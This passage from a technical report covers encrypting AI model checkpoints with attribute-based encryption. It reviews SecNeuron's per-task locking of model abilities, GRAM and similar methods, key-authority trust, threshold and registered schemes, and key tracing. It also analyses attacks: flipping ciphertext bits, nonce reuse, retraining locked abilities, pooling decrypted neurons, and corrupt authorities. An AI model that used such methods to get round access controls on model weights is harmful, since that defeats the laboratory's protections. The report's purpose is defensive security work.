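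A file made from several subsets needs the restrictions of each. If a job combines books and medical records into one training file, that file's policy should be (books policy) AND (medical policy). Search indexes, samples and cached copies also need the restrictions of their source data, because they can contain the original text.

Training programs often read a dataset in random order, so chunk size affects speed. To read one 10 kB document from a 64 MiB chunk, the software has to decrypt more than 6,000 times as much data as it needs. Smaller chunks reduce this waste but require more tags and hashes.

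Policy keys are useful when a dataset contains many small records that arrive separately. Suppose ten million records fall under 40 policies, and each record has its own data key. Based on the worst-case benchmarks, opening ten million CP-ABE headers would take three and a half days, and the headers would occupy 195 GB. With policy keys, the reader would perform 40 CP-ABE decryptions and ten million X25519 decryptions, which would take about eight minutes in total. The machines that collect the records need only the public halves of the policy keys. If the records arrive together, using one data key for each subset is simpler.

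Readable policies need extra care with medical data. Zhang and Datta (2024) point out in *Blockchain-enabled data governance for privacy-preserved sharing of confidential data* that a policy on a medical record can reveal which specialists may read it, and therefore the patient's illness. A policy that covers a large subset of the data reveals less than one written for a single patient.

### Common failures

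**Data keys in memory or logs.** Python may leave a key in memory after a program has finished with it, so erasing the key takes deliberate effort. MindSpore warns users to overwrite the key themselves and provides code for doing so. But its command-line conversion tool takes the decryption key as part of the command, where shell histories and process monitors may record it. The laboratory's software should pass keys directly between functions, disable crash dumps, and keep keys out of error messages. A test can run the software with a dummy key, then search the logs for it.

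**Plaintext caches.** Zhu and colleagues' library keeps each decrypted tensor in memory to avoid decrypting it again. This is reasonable on an inference server, but the operating system may move that memory to disk when space runs low. MindSpore's conversion tool turns an encrypted model into an unencrypted file. Evaluation scripts may also write unencrypted temporary copies, which backup software can then copy elsewhere. Encrypting local disks, disabling swap space and deleting temporary files after every run reduce the risk.

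If software skips the integrity tag check, an attacker can change the weights without knowing any key. Flipping a bit in the ciphertext flips the same bit in the decrypted data. One bit of each weight stores its sign, so an attacker who knows the file's layout can reverse the sign of chosen weights. Günther notes that confidentiality also suffers, because an attacker may learn about the data by submitting altered ciphertexts and watching how the system responds.

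Suppose the laboratory reuses the checkpoint's data key to encrypt a set of test questions, and locks that key in a second header under the policy "role: evaluator". The low-clearance evaluator is authorized to open this header and can then use the key to decrypt the checkpoint too. CP-ABE has worked correctly, but the checkpoint is now protected only by the weaker of the two policies. If both files number their chunks from zero, they also repeat nonces under the same key. Encryption software can prevent this by generating a new data key for each file and refusing to accept one from the user.

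A laboratory may want two headers for the same file, for example to admit an outside testing company without encrypting 1 TB again. Anyone who satisfies either header's policy can then open the file. Adding a header with a stricter policy does not restrict access while copies of the original header exist.

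## Unlocking different parts of one model for different holders

Encrypting a checkpoint under one policy gives each holder either the whole model or none of it. SecNeuron, which Wang and colleagues described in June 2025, divides a language model into parts that serve different tasks and encrypts each part under its own policy. A hospital could download the same encrypted file as everyone else and unlock the model's medical abilities but not its ability to write code.

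The design is for models that run on the customer's own machines. The customer controls the hardware and can remove any filter the developer adds, so Wang and colleagues treat the customer as the attacker. They try to keep the forbidden abilities out of the weights the customer can read.

### Finding the neurons for each task

A neuron here is a unit in one of the model's feed-forward layers, with input weights, a bias and output weights. Its activation is the number it produces for a given input. For each task t, the software runs sample data through the model and calculates the average absolute activation of each neuron n, I(t, n).

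Neurons with high activations on code are not necessarily specific to code, because some are active on almost everything. The score therefore includes a penalty:

S(t, n) = I(t, n) − λ · max I(t′, n)

The maximum is over all the other tasks t′, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose neuron A has an average activation of 0.9 on code and 0.8 on health questions, while neuron B averages 0.6 and 0.1. A would rank first for code on activation alone. With λ = 1, A scores 0.1 and B scores 0.5, so B ranks first.

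The software ranks the neurons for each task and selects the highest-scoring ones until their combined score reaches a chosen share of the total. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this method locked abilities more selectively than ranking by activation alone.

### One key for each set of neurons

Several tasks can still select the same neuron, so the software sorts the neurons into non-overlapping sets according to exactly which tasks selected them. Two tasks produce four sets, and five tasks produce up to 32. Each set gets its own AES key, and CP-ABE encrypts that key under a policy.

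The policy has two layers. In the upper layer, the developer writes a rule for who may use each task. The lower layer is fixed, and uses OR to join the rules of all the tasks that selected a set. Suppose the laboratory lets high-clearance evaluators and custodians use a model's coding ability, and lets all evaluators and custodians use its medical ability:

| Neurons selected for | Policy on their key | Low-clearance evaluator | High-clearance evaluator |
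|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | (role: evaluator AND clearance: high) OR role: custodian | Locked | Open |
| Health only | role: evaluator OR role: custodian | Open | Open |
| Both tasks | Either of the policies above | Open | Open |
| Neither task | Either of the policies above | Open | Open |

The high-clearance engineer satisfies none of these policies, so they cannot open any of the neurons. The OR protects permitted tasks because a holder receives every neuron that any of their tasks selected. Locking the code task therefore removes only the code neurons that no permitted task also selected.

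The holder's software deletes locked neurons because the ciphertext in them would act as random weights and ruin the model's output. Locking a single task removes about 12% of the feed-forward neurons, which also saves memory.

The software can find the locked neurons with a map that records which key each neuron uses. Without the map, it tries every available key on every neuron and checks whether the result looks like trained weights. Wrongly decrypted floating-point weights include implausibly large values, and wrongly decrypted 8-bit weights are spread too evenly. Wang and colleagues report no errors from this check. AES-GCM tags would also show whether a key is correct, and they would detect tampering, which the check is not designed to do. With about half a million neurons, the tags would add roughly 8 MB to a 6.4 GB model.

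### What it costs

Wang and colleagues measured these costs for OPT-6.7B, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, set up with five tasks:

| Operation | Time | Data to send |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the model | 136.65 s | 6.4 GB, plus 8.9 kB of CP-ABE ciphertext |
| Decrypting with the map | 44.87 s | 513 kB for the map |
| Decrypting without the map | 167.48 s | Nothing extra |
| Issuing a key with different permissions | 0.006 s | 694 bytes |

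CP-ABE accounts for only 0.12 seconds of the encryption time. The remaining time works out to a speed of about 47 MB per second, roughly 150 times slower than the AES-GCM speed that Zhu and colleagues measured on other hardware. Processing the neurons one at a time is a likely cause. At that rate, encrypting a 1 TB checkpoint would take about six hours.

The 0.006 seconds covers only making the new key. The holder then has to decrypt the model again, which took as long as before in the same measurements.

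### How much ability remains

The tests covered one image model and two sizes each of OPT, Galactica and Gemma-2, ranging from 6.7 to 30 billion parameters. The language tasks were code, health, email, stories, maths and scientific papers, each represented by a public dataset. The dataset listed for maths is "camel-ai/physics", so the maths results may describe physics problems.

According to the abstract, SecNeuron holds accuracy on unauthorised tasks below 25% and costs authorised tasks no more than 2%. The results for Gemma-2-27b with five tasks do not support either figure. The table shows four of the six permission settings tested, with accuracy in per cent:

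| Unlocked tasks | Health | Email | Code | Maths | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 53.99 | 63.03 | 81.99 | 86.35 | 60.08 |
| Maths, stories | 21.64 (locked) | 29.44 (locked) | 36.73 (locked) | 82.69 | 55.95 |
| Email, code, stories | 27.0 (locked) | 60.56 | 78.20 | 47.03 (locked) | 59.25 |
| Email, maths, stories | 27.76 (locked) | 59.95 | 50.75 (locked) | 84.95 | 59.41 |

Across both models in this test, Gemma-2-27b and OPT-6.7B, only four of the 15 results for a locked task in a partly unlocked model are below 25%. Permitted tasks lose up to 4.1 percentage points. Wang and colleagues explain that they used one selection threshold for every task and that adjusting it for each task could improve the results, but they do not report a five-task test with adjusted thresholds.

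When every task is locked, accuracy is 0%, which shows that the encryption works against a holder with no keys. A harder test is to lock one task and check that the model can still do the others.

### What next-token accuracy measures

These percentages are the share of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model predicts correctly when given the genuine preceding text from the dataset. They do not measure how often the model completes a task. Much of any program, such as closing brackets and repeated variable names, is easy to predict, so a model that cannot write a working program might still score well.

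A model's score also does not determine whether its output is useful. If each prediction were independent, the unlocked Gemma model would reproduce a given 20-token passage less than 2% of the time, yet it can write working code because most programs can be written in many ways. At a score of 50.75%, the chance of an exact match falls to about one in 780,000, but that does not show whether the model can still solve simple programming problems.

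Wang and colleagues offer more direct evidence from malicious code, where accuracy on a dataset fell from 59% to 15%. They also gave Gemma-2-27b a prompt that could help someone write ransomware. The unlocked model produced suitable code, and the locked one produced nothing meaningful. They report the code accuracy in this example only as above 35%, so the example may not show what happens at 50.75%.

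A laboratory could settle the question by giving the locked model several attempts at each programming problem and running its programs against automated tests. For medical abilities, the laboratory could use exam questions with known answers.

Locking a task also made it harder to extract the task's training data. With the email task locked on OPT-6.7B, an attack that reconstructs personal details succeeded less than 5% of the time, down from about 30%.

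### Could a holder train the ability back?

Wang and colleagues write that recovering a locked ability would take an exhaustive search of 2¹²⁸ possibilities. That is the search needed to guess an AES key and recover the original neurons. A holder does not need the original neurons if they can train the remaining ones to perform the same function. They have the rest of the model in readable form, and it was trained on code along with everything else.

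Wang and colleagues report no test of this attack, but evidence from related methods suggests it could succeed. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) examined language models trained to recognise names in text. After the researchers deleted neurons that represented important concepts and retrained the models, performance recovered. The concepts had moved to other neurons, some of which already represented something similar.

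*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that makes a finished model uncertain about a chosen subject. Fine-tuning the model (training it a little further) on 512 passages about that subject mostly reversed the effect. SecNeuron deletes neurons instead of adjusting them, so its results could differ, but a laboratory should run the same test before relying on it.

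### Gaps in the cryptographic description

The algorithms as Wang and colleagues wrote them appear to contain three errors. The software may work differently, so anyone considering SecNeuron should check the code.

Two of the algorithms generate a "64-bit AES key", but AES accepts only keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. This may be a slip, but if the software uses 64 random bits and pads them to a valid length, an attacker needs at most 2⁶⁴ guesses instead of the claimed 2¹²⁸. Trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about seven months.

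SecNeuron uses AES in counter mode, which turns each number in a sequence into 16 bytes of pseudorandom keystream. As with AES-GCM nonces, the software must never reuse a number with the same key. The algorithm starts each neuron's counter at that neuron's index. Suppose each neuron has 4,096 input weights of one byte each, so encrypting them takes 256 blocks. Neuron 100 would use the numbers 100 to 355, and neuron 101 would use 101 to 356. If both neurons are in the same set, and so share a key, 255 of their 256 keystream blocks are identical.

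As with a repeated nonce, the overlap would reveal how the two neurons' weights differ. The same piece of keystream could also cover weights from dozens of nearby neurons. For each keystream byte, the attacker could try all 256 possible values and keep the one that makes the decrypted values look most like trained weights, much as SecNeuron does to recognise a correct key.

There would be no overlap if the software gave each neuron its own range of numbers, for instance by putting the index in a separate part of the counter. The input weights, output weights and bias would need separate ranges too. The citation for the AES library does not show whether the software does this, because it points to a tool for encrypting files with GPG. The security proof does not show it either, because it assumes that the AES encryption is secure.

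As described, key generation uses the public key and a list of attributes but not the master secret key, which would let anyone make a key for any attributes. The setup algorithm does create a master secret key, so the description probably just omits it from the inputs to key generation.

### Pooling decrypted neurons

CP-ABE stops two holders from combining their attribute keys, but it doesn't stop them from sharing neurons they have already decrypted. If one holder may use the model's coding ability and another its health ability, they can exchange neurons so that each has both. This is easy because they started from the same encrypted file, in which every neuron has a fixed position. A group whose permissions together cover every task can rebuild the complete model.

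Wang and colleagues place holders sharing their unlocked parts outside their threat model, and suggest forbidding it in the access policy or using protected hardware. However, an access policy cannot prevent this sharing, because each holder satisfies the policy for the part they share.

They do claim protection against holders who pool their neurons to gain a task that none of them may use. The proof assumes that each task has enough neurons of its own to keep its accuracy below a chosen limit, whatever else is unlocked. The Gemma results show why the choice of limit matters. A holder with permission for maths and stories gets 36.73% on code. If someone with permission for email shares their neurons with that holder, the combined model is the one in the last row of the table, which gets 50.75%. Pooling raises accuracy on code by 14 points, even though neither person has permission for it.

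### Permissions that cannot be taken back

Adding a permission takes only a small new key, but removing one is harder because the holder still has the old key and the encrypted file, and may have saved the decrypted weights. One of Wang and colleagues' examples is a device that locks certain abilities when it switches to a child mode. This works if the device deletes the old keys and weights and the child cannot interfere, but not against a customer who controls the machine and wants to keep the ability.

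Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, consider a model that needs new permission from its owner for every input, so the owner can end access by refusing further requests. Checking a digital signature before running the model is not enough, because anyone with the weights can delete the check. Cheng and colleagues prove that indistinguishability obfuscation, a theoretical method of hiding how a program works, could make the check inseparable from the model. They expect a full solution to take years of research. They also prove that no design can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted queries, because the answers reveal what the model does.

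### Building the separation into training

SecNeuron searches for separable neurons after training has mixed the tasks together, whereas GRAM, a method from Roland and colleagues, separates the tasks during training. GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject beside the main feed-forward layers. For example, text about virology always updates the virology module but updates the rest of the model only some of the time, so deleting the module removes much of what the model learned about virology.

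Researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When they deleted a subject from the model and then fine-tuned it on that subject, it improved about as little as a model that had never seen the subject's data. The pattern held in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

GRAM does not use encryption, but a laboratory could store each module as a separate file with its own data key and key header. In the 800-million-parameter model, each module has 49.2 million parameters, or about 98 MB at two bytes per parameter. CP-ABE would control who can decrypt each module, and there would be experimental evidence that the model is weaker without that module. Holders could still share modules after decrypting them.

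The laboratory would have to choose the subjects before an expensive training run. Roland and colleagues also warn that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one. Wang and colleagues report a similar limit and advise developers to treat Python and Java as a single task. Offensive and defensive cybersecurity may be just as hard to separate. GRAM's effects after instruction tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, are also unknown.

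El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, publish all the weights in readable form but keep secret the arrangement that enables the model's private abilities. The key lists which attention heads and neurons to swap, affecting about 5% of the parameters. Without the key, the model works normally but lacks the private abilities. For a model with 650 million parameters, the key is smaller than 13 KiB, so a laboratory could encrypt it with a data key and control access through CP-ABE.

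In their main test, El Feghali and colleagues taught a 180-million-parameter model 400 invented biographies that only the key could unlock. Fine-tuning the public version on half of them revealed nothing about the others, and applying 90% of the key recovered almost nothing. This test favours the method, though, because an attacker cannot learn invented facts elsewhere. In another experiment they locked a model's Spanish ability, which an attacker could recover by training the model on public Spanish text. The researchers offer no cryptographic proof and acknowledge that stronger attacks might succeed.

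Two other designs tie a model's performance to a key. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) scrambles the model's internal values for unauthorised users. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) uses a small group of important weights as the key, so that authorised users can update the model without breaking the lock. It leaves key rotation and revocation for future work.

If users do not need the weights, the developer can keep them private. *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) keeps the model on the developer's server and attaches small add-ons that make it refuse tasks a customer has not paid for. The server identifies customers by their accounts, so it can withdraw a permission at the next request. Because the weights stay on the server, customers have no decrypted neurons to pool. *Locket* reduced the success rate of attacks using adversarial prompts to 5% or less. The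 weights must stay private, because anyone who had them could run the model without the add-ons.

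## Issuing keys and limiting trust in the key authority

The key authority issues every attribute key. If its records are wrong, the wrong people receive working keys, and anyone who steals the master secret key can decrypt every file encrypted under it.

### Issuing a key

When the high-clearance evaluator joins the laboratory, the authority issues a key in five steps:

1. The evaluator proves their identity, for example with a hardware security token. A machine would sign a challenge with its own identity key.
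2. The authority looks up the attributes that the security office and team leaders have certified for that identity. It never accepts attributes from the person asking.
3. It generates one key for {role: evaluator, clearance: high}.
4. It encrypts this key so that only the evaluator's token or computer security chip can unlock it, then sends it.
5. It records the holder, the attributes, the time and the name of whoever certified each attribute. The log should be on a separate system that the authority's administrators cannot edit.

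Few security chips can compute pairings, so the attribute key usually has to enter ordinary memory during decryption. The chip protects the key in storage, but an intruder who controls the computer while the evaluator is opening a file can copy the key from memory.

Cloudflare automates these steps for its machines. Each machine has an RSA key as its identity. As Ladd and colleagues describe, the company's configuration system uses that key to authenticate the machine to the authority, which runs on a few tightly controlled computers.

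### When the staff directory is wrong

Suppose a clerk mixes up two staff numbers, and the directory lists the low-clearance evaluator as "clearance: high". The authority follows its procedure and issues a key for {role: evaluator, clearance: high}. No test of the key can reveal the mistake, because the key is as valid as the high-clearance evaluator's. The key opens this checkpoint and every earlier one encrypted under the same policy.

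The clerk may correct the directory the next day, but the key keeps working, whereas an ordinary access server would refuse the next request.

Anyone who can edit the directory can also cause this deliberately by listing an accomplice as a custodian and waiting for the authority to issue the key. Permission to edit the directory is therefore almost as powerful as the master secret key, although misusing that permission at least leaves an entry in the log.

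The laboratory can require the certifying office to sign each attribute, so that an intruder in the database cannot forge one. It can also require a second person to approve attributes that give access to valuable files. That person will notice more mistakes, and be less likely to approve by habit, if the software shows what the new key would open (such as "1,000 checkpoints") and not just the attribute (such as "clearance: high").

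### The escrow problem

Anyone who steals the master secret key can use it on their own computer to decrypt files or make new attribute keys. This leaves no trace in the ciphertexts or in the authority's log, however carefully the log is kept. In Waters's scheme, the master secret key is only 48 bytes on the curve that Cloudflare uses.

The key authority can always decrypt, which cryptographers call the escrow problem. Ordinary public-key encryption avoids this because people generate their own key pairs and keep the private key to themselves. Hohenberger, Lu and colleagues call escrow and the risk of key theft a common impediment to deploying attribute-based encryption in *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption*. They stress that the authority has to protect its secret for the lifetime of the system, since a theft at any point exposes every ciphertext.

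Ladd and colleagues argue that the key authority needs no more trust than a traditional access-control authority. At Cloudflare, the key authority is part of the certificate authority that secures all critical internal services. An attacker who took over that certificate authority could do much worse than break the attribute-based encryption.

This is a reasonable argument for Cloudflare, and part of it applies to a laboratory. An intruder who can impersonate any internal machine may be able to collect decrypted weights from the machines that run them. A CP-ABE authority also has the advantage that a laboratory could keep it switched off and start it once a week to issue keys, whereas an access server has to be online whenever somebody opens a file.

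The argument is weaker for stored weights, for two reasons. First, a thief who has the master secret key can decrypt files offline. An intruder who controls an access server has to request each file before losing control, and moving terabytes through the server may attract attention. The thief with the key needs only the encrypted files, which the laboratory may have guarded loosely because they were encrypted.

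The second reason is that past files are exposed too. As with a quantum attack, new keys cannot protect encrypted checkpoints that a thief has already copied. Replacing the keys therefore does not make a leaked model secret again, whereas a website whose private key leaks can recover by getting a new certificate.

An access server could be just as dangerous if it kept all its data keys under one master key that an intruder could copy. The danger in both designs depends on whether the secret can be copied off the machine.

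Two simple measures limit the damage from a stolen master secret key without a new scheme. The laboratory can set up a separate master secret key for each major project, though some people would then need several attribute keys. It can also combine CP-ABE with ML-KEM, as it might to guard against quantum computers. If the authority does not have the shared ML-KEM private key, a thief who steals the master secret key from it cannot decrypt anything without also stealing the ML-KEM key, but 250 people and machines might have that key.

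### Sharing the master secret among officers

A more thorough remedy is to divide the master secret among several officers, so that issuing an attribute key requires a quorum of them. Key holders do not need the quorum's approval to decrypt files.

Waters's scheme suits this approach because α appears in only one part of an attribute key. Oualha (2025), in *Anonymous Authentication Using Attribute-Based Encryption*, writes that part as the master secret key multiplied by a public value raised to the holder's random number, which is K = g^α · (g^a)^t in the earlier notation. Officers can each contribute part of the exponent, and multiplying their results adds the parts.

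Suppose that α = 5 and three officers have shares from the line q(x) = 5 + 3x modulo 17. Their shares are 8, 11 and 14. Officers 1 and 2 can recover α by doubling the first share and subtracting the second, because 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. To issue a key without calculating α, each officer multiplies their own share by its weight, 2 or −1, and picks a random number. With a = 3, as before, the calculation is:

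| Part of the key | Officer 1 (random number 7) | Officer 2 (random number 12) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | g^(16 + 21) = g^3 | g^(−11 + 36) = g^8 | g^11 |
| L | g^7 | g^12 | g^2 |
| Component for attribute x | H(x)^7 | H(x)^12 | H(x)^2 |

The evaluator multiplies the two partial keys and gets the same key as in the earlier example, with t = 2 and K = g^(α + 6) = g^11. Neither officer has seen α, g^α or the final t.

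The two officers can also check the attributes separately. If officer 1 approves "clearance: high" and officer 2 does not, the evaluator receives H(clearance: high)^7 but not H(clearance: high)^12. The combined key requires both values for each attribute, so it contains only the attributes that both officers approved.

If one person chooses α during setup and divides it, that person could keep a copy. Each officer can instead choose a random line and send every officer, including themselves, the line's value at the recipient's point. Each officer then adds up the values they receive. These sums are shares of an α that nobody has seen, and the officers can calculate the public value e(g, g)^α by multiplying their individual contributions.

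The officers must also make sure that nobody knows a, because anyone who did could extract g^α from a single attribute key. Issuing keys and encrypting files require only g^a, so the officers can hash a published phrase to a group element and use the result as g^a without anyone learning a.

The laboratory still depends on the officers after sharing the master secret among them. Any two of them can rebuild it, as can an intruder who breaks into two of their machines. Murshid, Sarkar and Mandal (2026) note in *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* that threshold schemes remain vulnerable to collusion between authorities. Two officers may also make the same mistake if they rely on the same staff directory.

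The example shows that the arithmetic works for Waters's scheme, but it does not prove that the whole procedure is secure. TKN20 has more complicated keys. In Ladd and colleagues' sample code for CIRCL, a single function uses the whole master secret key. A laboratory that wanted shared issuing with CIRCL would therefore need new code and a cryptographer to review it.

### Separate authorities for separate attributes

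Officers who share a master secret all have the same power. In a multi-authority scheme, each authority has its own secret and can issue keys only for its own attributes. A laboratory could let the personnel office issue role keys and the clearance office issue clearance keys.

Melissa Chase proposed the first scheme with multiple authorities in 2007. It still had a central authority, which gave each of the others a secret seed. Zhang and Datta point out that this central authority could decrypt any ciphertext. Lewko and Waters removed the central authority in 2011. In their design, anyone can become an authority by publishing a public key, and the authorities never need to communicate.

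Without a central authority, nobody can pick one random number t for all of a person's attributes. Lewko and Waters replace t with a hash of the person's global identifier, a string such as a staff number that every office uses for the same person. Lu, Waters and Wu explain in *Multi-Authority Registered Attribute-Based Encryption* that the hash gives separate authorities a common source of randomness, which ties together the keys they issue to the same person.

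For each attribute, the responsible office has two secret numbers, α and y. It gives the holder the key g^α · H(identifier)^y, where H is a public hash function. Each office can calculate H(identifier) on its own, so the two offices need to agree only on the identifier.

The person encrypting a file splits the secret s into shares as usual. They also split the number zero with the same matrix. For the evaluator branch of the checkpoint's policy, the shares of s = 7 are 11 and 13, and the shares of zero could be 5 and −5. A holder with the right keys can calculate one value for each row, where h stands for e(H(identifier), g):

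| Row | Issuing office | What the holder obtains |
|---|---|---|
| role: evaluator | Personnel | e(g, g)^11 · h^5 |
| clearance: high | Clearance | e(g, g)^13 · h^(−5) |

If both keys carry the same identifier, multiplying the results cancels h and leaves e(g, g)^24. Exponents are reduced modulo 17, so this equals e(g, g)^7, the mask on the message. If the low-clearance evaluator supplies the first row and the engineer supplies the second, their values of h differ, so the two factors do not cancel.

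The scheme therefore relies on consistent, unique identifiers. If the personnel office uses staff numbers and the clearance office uses email addresses, even the high-clearance evaluator's keys will not work together. If two people ever receive the same identifier, they can pool their keys, so a laboratory should never reassign the staff number of someone who has left.

How much one corrupt office can do depends on the policy. A corrupt clearance office could issue "clearance: high" to the low-clearance evaluator, who could then open the checkpoint. To open it itself, the office would also need a "role: evaluator" key, so it would have to steal one or get an evaluator to cooperate. A corrupt personnel office could open the checkpoint without help by issuing itself "role: custodian" and using the second branch.

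The laboratory can fix this imbalance by changing the second branch to (role: custodian AND clearance: high) and requiring custodians to have high clearance. Every branch then depends on both offices. In general, a policy is only as strong as the branch that depends on the fewest independent offices.

Zhang and Datta found that a dishonest authority could attack several multi-authority schemes by calculating its own public key from those of the honest authorities. It could then decrypt files without the attribute keys that the policy requires. To prevent this, they require each authority to prove that it knows the secret behind its public key. They also warn that a single party running the initial setup could insert a backdoor, so they have several parties run the setup together.

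Each office still has a long-term secret. If someone steals the personnel office's secret five years from now, every old file whose policy has a custodian branch that relies only on that office is exposed.

### Holders who make their own keys

Registered attribute-based encryption removes the authority's long-term secret. Each holder generates a key pair and keeps the private half, as with ordinary public-key encryption. They register the public half and their attributes with a curator, which combines all the registered public keys into one short master public key. The curator gives each holder a helper key that they need for decryption. The curator holds no secrets, and anyone can check its calculations by repeating them.

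The scheme by Hohenberger and colleagues works because the curator can publish the values a holder needs to cancel other holders' contributions without publishing the value needed to cancel the holder's own. Before anyone registers, a trusted procedure creates a public setup string with a numbered slot for each future holder. Each slot i has two hidden numbers, tᵢ and uᵢ. The string includes g^(tᵢuⱼ) for every pair of different slots i and j, but omits g^(tᵢuᵢ).

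For each attribute, the master public key contains the product of the values g^(uⱼ) for everyone who lacks that attribute. In the running example, the low-clearance evaluator and the custodian lack "clearance: high", so both of their values mask any row encrypted for that attribute.

The high-clearance evaluator's slot differs from those of the custodian and the low-clearance evaluator, so the curator can use the setup string to make a helper key that cancels both of their values. The low-clearance evaluator can cancel the custodian's value but not their own, which would require the missing g^(tᵢuᵢ), so they cannot use the row.

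Private keys work in a similar way. The master public key includes a contribution from every holder's private number. A holder's helper key cancels every contribution except their own, which the holder cancels with the private number they have never shared.

Hohenberger and colleagues let people join one at a time by running several copies of the scheme, each twice the size of the one before. A system for 256 people needs nine copies, with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 slots. A new holder takes a slot in every copy that has room. When a copy fills up, the curator publishes a new master public key for it and empties the smaller copies for later arrivals. Each holder needs a new helper key at most nine times, and each file needs up to nine key headers.

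The main cost of the original scheme is the setup string, which grows with the square of the number of people and also with the number of attributes. For 256 people and 18 attributes, it has roughly 1.2 million group elements, ignoring smaller factors. Stracovsky, Waters and Wu, in *Pairing-Based Registered ABE for Boolean Formulas with a Linear-Size CRS*, reduce it to exactly three elements per slot, or 768. On the curve that Cloudflare uses, their formulas give these approximate sizes for the 256-slot copy:

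| Item | Size |
|---|---|
| Setup string | 62 kB |
| Public key that each holder registers | 24.5 kB |
| Master public key | 1.8 kB |
| Helper key for each holder | 1.2 kB |

The smaller copies roughly double the first two figures. A laboratory can easily handle these sizes. Before 2022, the closest alternatives were far less practical. Hohenberger and colleagues cite an estimate of 4.5 terabytes for a single ciphertext in an improved registration-based scheme with two billion users.

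The smaller setup string comes with a weaker security proof, which covers only attackers who make some choices in advance. Stracovsky and colleagues also give a version with adaptive security, but it limits policy length and has larger keys.

Registered schemes still depend on a few things going right:

- **Setup.** Whoever creates the setup string sees numbers that would let them decrypt everything. Several parties can create it together, and the same string can serve many systems. The danger is therefore limited to one event, whereas an ordinary authority has to protect its secret for years.
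- **Certification.** Hohenberger and colleagues state that the curator must verify a holder's attributes before registering them. A wrong entry in the staff directory does as much damage to later files as before.
- **The current master public key.** A dishonest curator could give the training job a different master public key that includes an accomplice registered as a custodian. The job should accept only a key that the laboratory has published in a signed log, where others can recalculate it.

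Registration also prevents new users from opening old files immediately, which ordinary CP-ABE would allow. A new evaluator's key is not part of the master public key that protected last month's checkpoint, so they cannot open that checkpoint until someone with access encrypts its data key again. The same limit protects old files from a corrupt curator, because an accomplice who registers today cannot read what the laboratory encrypted yesterday. The training job must also fetch the new master public key whenever somebody joins.

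A later scheme by Lu and colleagues allows several curators, so the personnel and clearance offices could each manage their own attributes without holding a secret. Its pairing-based version needs a large setup string and a fixed maximum number of users. Other researchers have built quantum-resistant versions from lattices, but Murshid and colleagues report that one of the assumptions behind them is under scrutiny. According to Stracovsky and colleagues, nobody appears to have successfully implemented the procedures that the lattice versions rely on.

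Pairing-based registered schemes are much closer to practical use, but the software that Stracovsky and colleagues mention implements related kinds of encryption, not these schemes. A laboratory protecting checkpoints now would therefore have to write its own implementation, which is riskier than running an ordinary authority with well-tested code.

### An authority inside secure hardware

The laboratory could keep an ordinary CP-ABE scheme and put the authority in hardware designed not to reveal the master secret key. In *Ciphertext Policy Attribute Based Encryption with Intel SGX*, Suryawanshi and Sural (2024) did this with an enclave, a region of memory that the processor encrypts and isolates from the operating system. After a remote server checks that the enclave is genuine, their software generates the master secret key inside it and encrypts the key before storing it outside. They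 report only a small increase in running time for files of up to 50 MB.

Their demonstration also shows why secure hardware is not enough. The hardware protects the master secret key but has no information about who has high clearance. Users who want to decrypt a file select their own attributes on a web form, and the enclave evaluates the policy against whatever they select, so the low-clearance evaluator could choose "clearance: high".

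A laboratory could program the enclave to accept only attributes that the certifying offices have signed, and to withhold each new key until a separate log server confirms that it has recorded the request. An administrator who controlled the host computer could then stop the authority from working, but could not issue a key secretly.

The laboratory would still have to trust the processor's manufacturer and the code inside the enclave. Researchers have extracted secrets from SGX enclaves several times, for example by measuring how a program affects the processor's caches. Because SGX normally encrypts stored data so that only the same processor can read it, the laboratory also needs a second copy of the master secret key in case the processor fails, and that copy could be stolen. Dividing it among officers prevents an attacker from getting the whole key from any one of them.

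The methods can also be combined. Each of the three officers in the earlier example could keep their share in a different type of secure hardware, so that a flaw in one type would expose at most one share.

### Lent, sold and leaked keys

None of these measures prevents the high-clearance evaluator from sharing their attribute key. Oualha describes attribute-based encryption as inherently identity-agnostic, which helps with anonymous access but conflicts with auditing and accountability. A colleague who borrows the evaluator's key can decrypt the checkpoint, and no record shows who did it.

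Secure hardware can make a key harder to copy if all decryption happens inside the hardware. The evaluator could still lend the device, but would then be without it, and the laboratory could ask to see it. Storage logs also help by recording who downloaded the encrypted file, as long as people cannot get it from an unmonitored copy.

Traceable schemes aim to identify the source of a leaked key. In a white-box scheme, the authority builds a number into each key that the holder cannot change without breaking the key. If investigators find the key for sale, they read the number and look up the holder. The fixed number prevents the re-randomisation that hides a key's source in Waters's scheme.

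A seller may instead offer a decryption service without revealing the key. Black-box tracing, which is designed for this case, has investigators send the service ciphertexts that only some holders' keys can open and see which ones it decrypts. If the service uses one key and always answers, each test can halve the list of suspects, so eight tests are enough for 250 holders. A seller could refuse suspicious requests or combine several holders' keys, and schemes that withstand these tactics are more complex.

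Tracing can also accuse the wrong person. In most schemes, the authority generates every key, so a corrupt authority could make a key containing the evaluator's number and leak it. A registered scheme provides better evidence when the leaked item is the private key for a registered public key, because only the holder should have had it. Even then, someone may have stolen it from the holder's computer.

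An evaluator can leak a model checkpoint's data key instead of their attribute key, and no key-tracing scheme can link that leak to them. Tracing is therefore most useful against someone who wants to sell continuing access to future checkpoints, which requires an attribute key or a service that uses one.

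## Withdrawing access and rotating keys

When the high-clearance evaluator leaves the laboratory, their attribute key can still decrypt the checkpoint. To end that access, the laboratory must change the keys other people hold, the headers on stored files, or the files themselves. People call all three changes revocation, although they serve different aims.

### Four aims

| Aim | Example | What the laboratory cannot undo |
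|---|---|---|
| Stop a leaver reading new artifacts | The evaluator resigns, and training continues | Nothing, if every encrypting job switches in time |
| Stop a leaver reading old stored artifacts | The evaluator could open 400 files and opened 12 | Any file the leaver has already copied in a form they can read |
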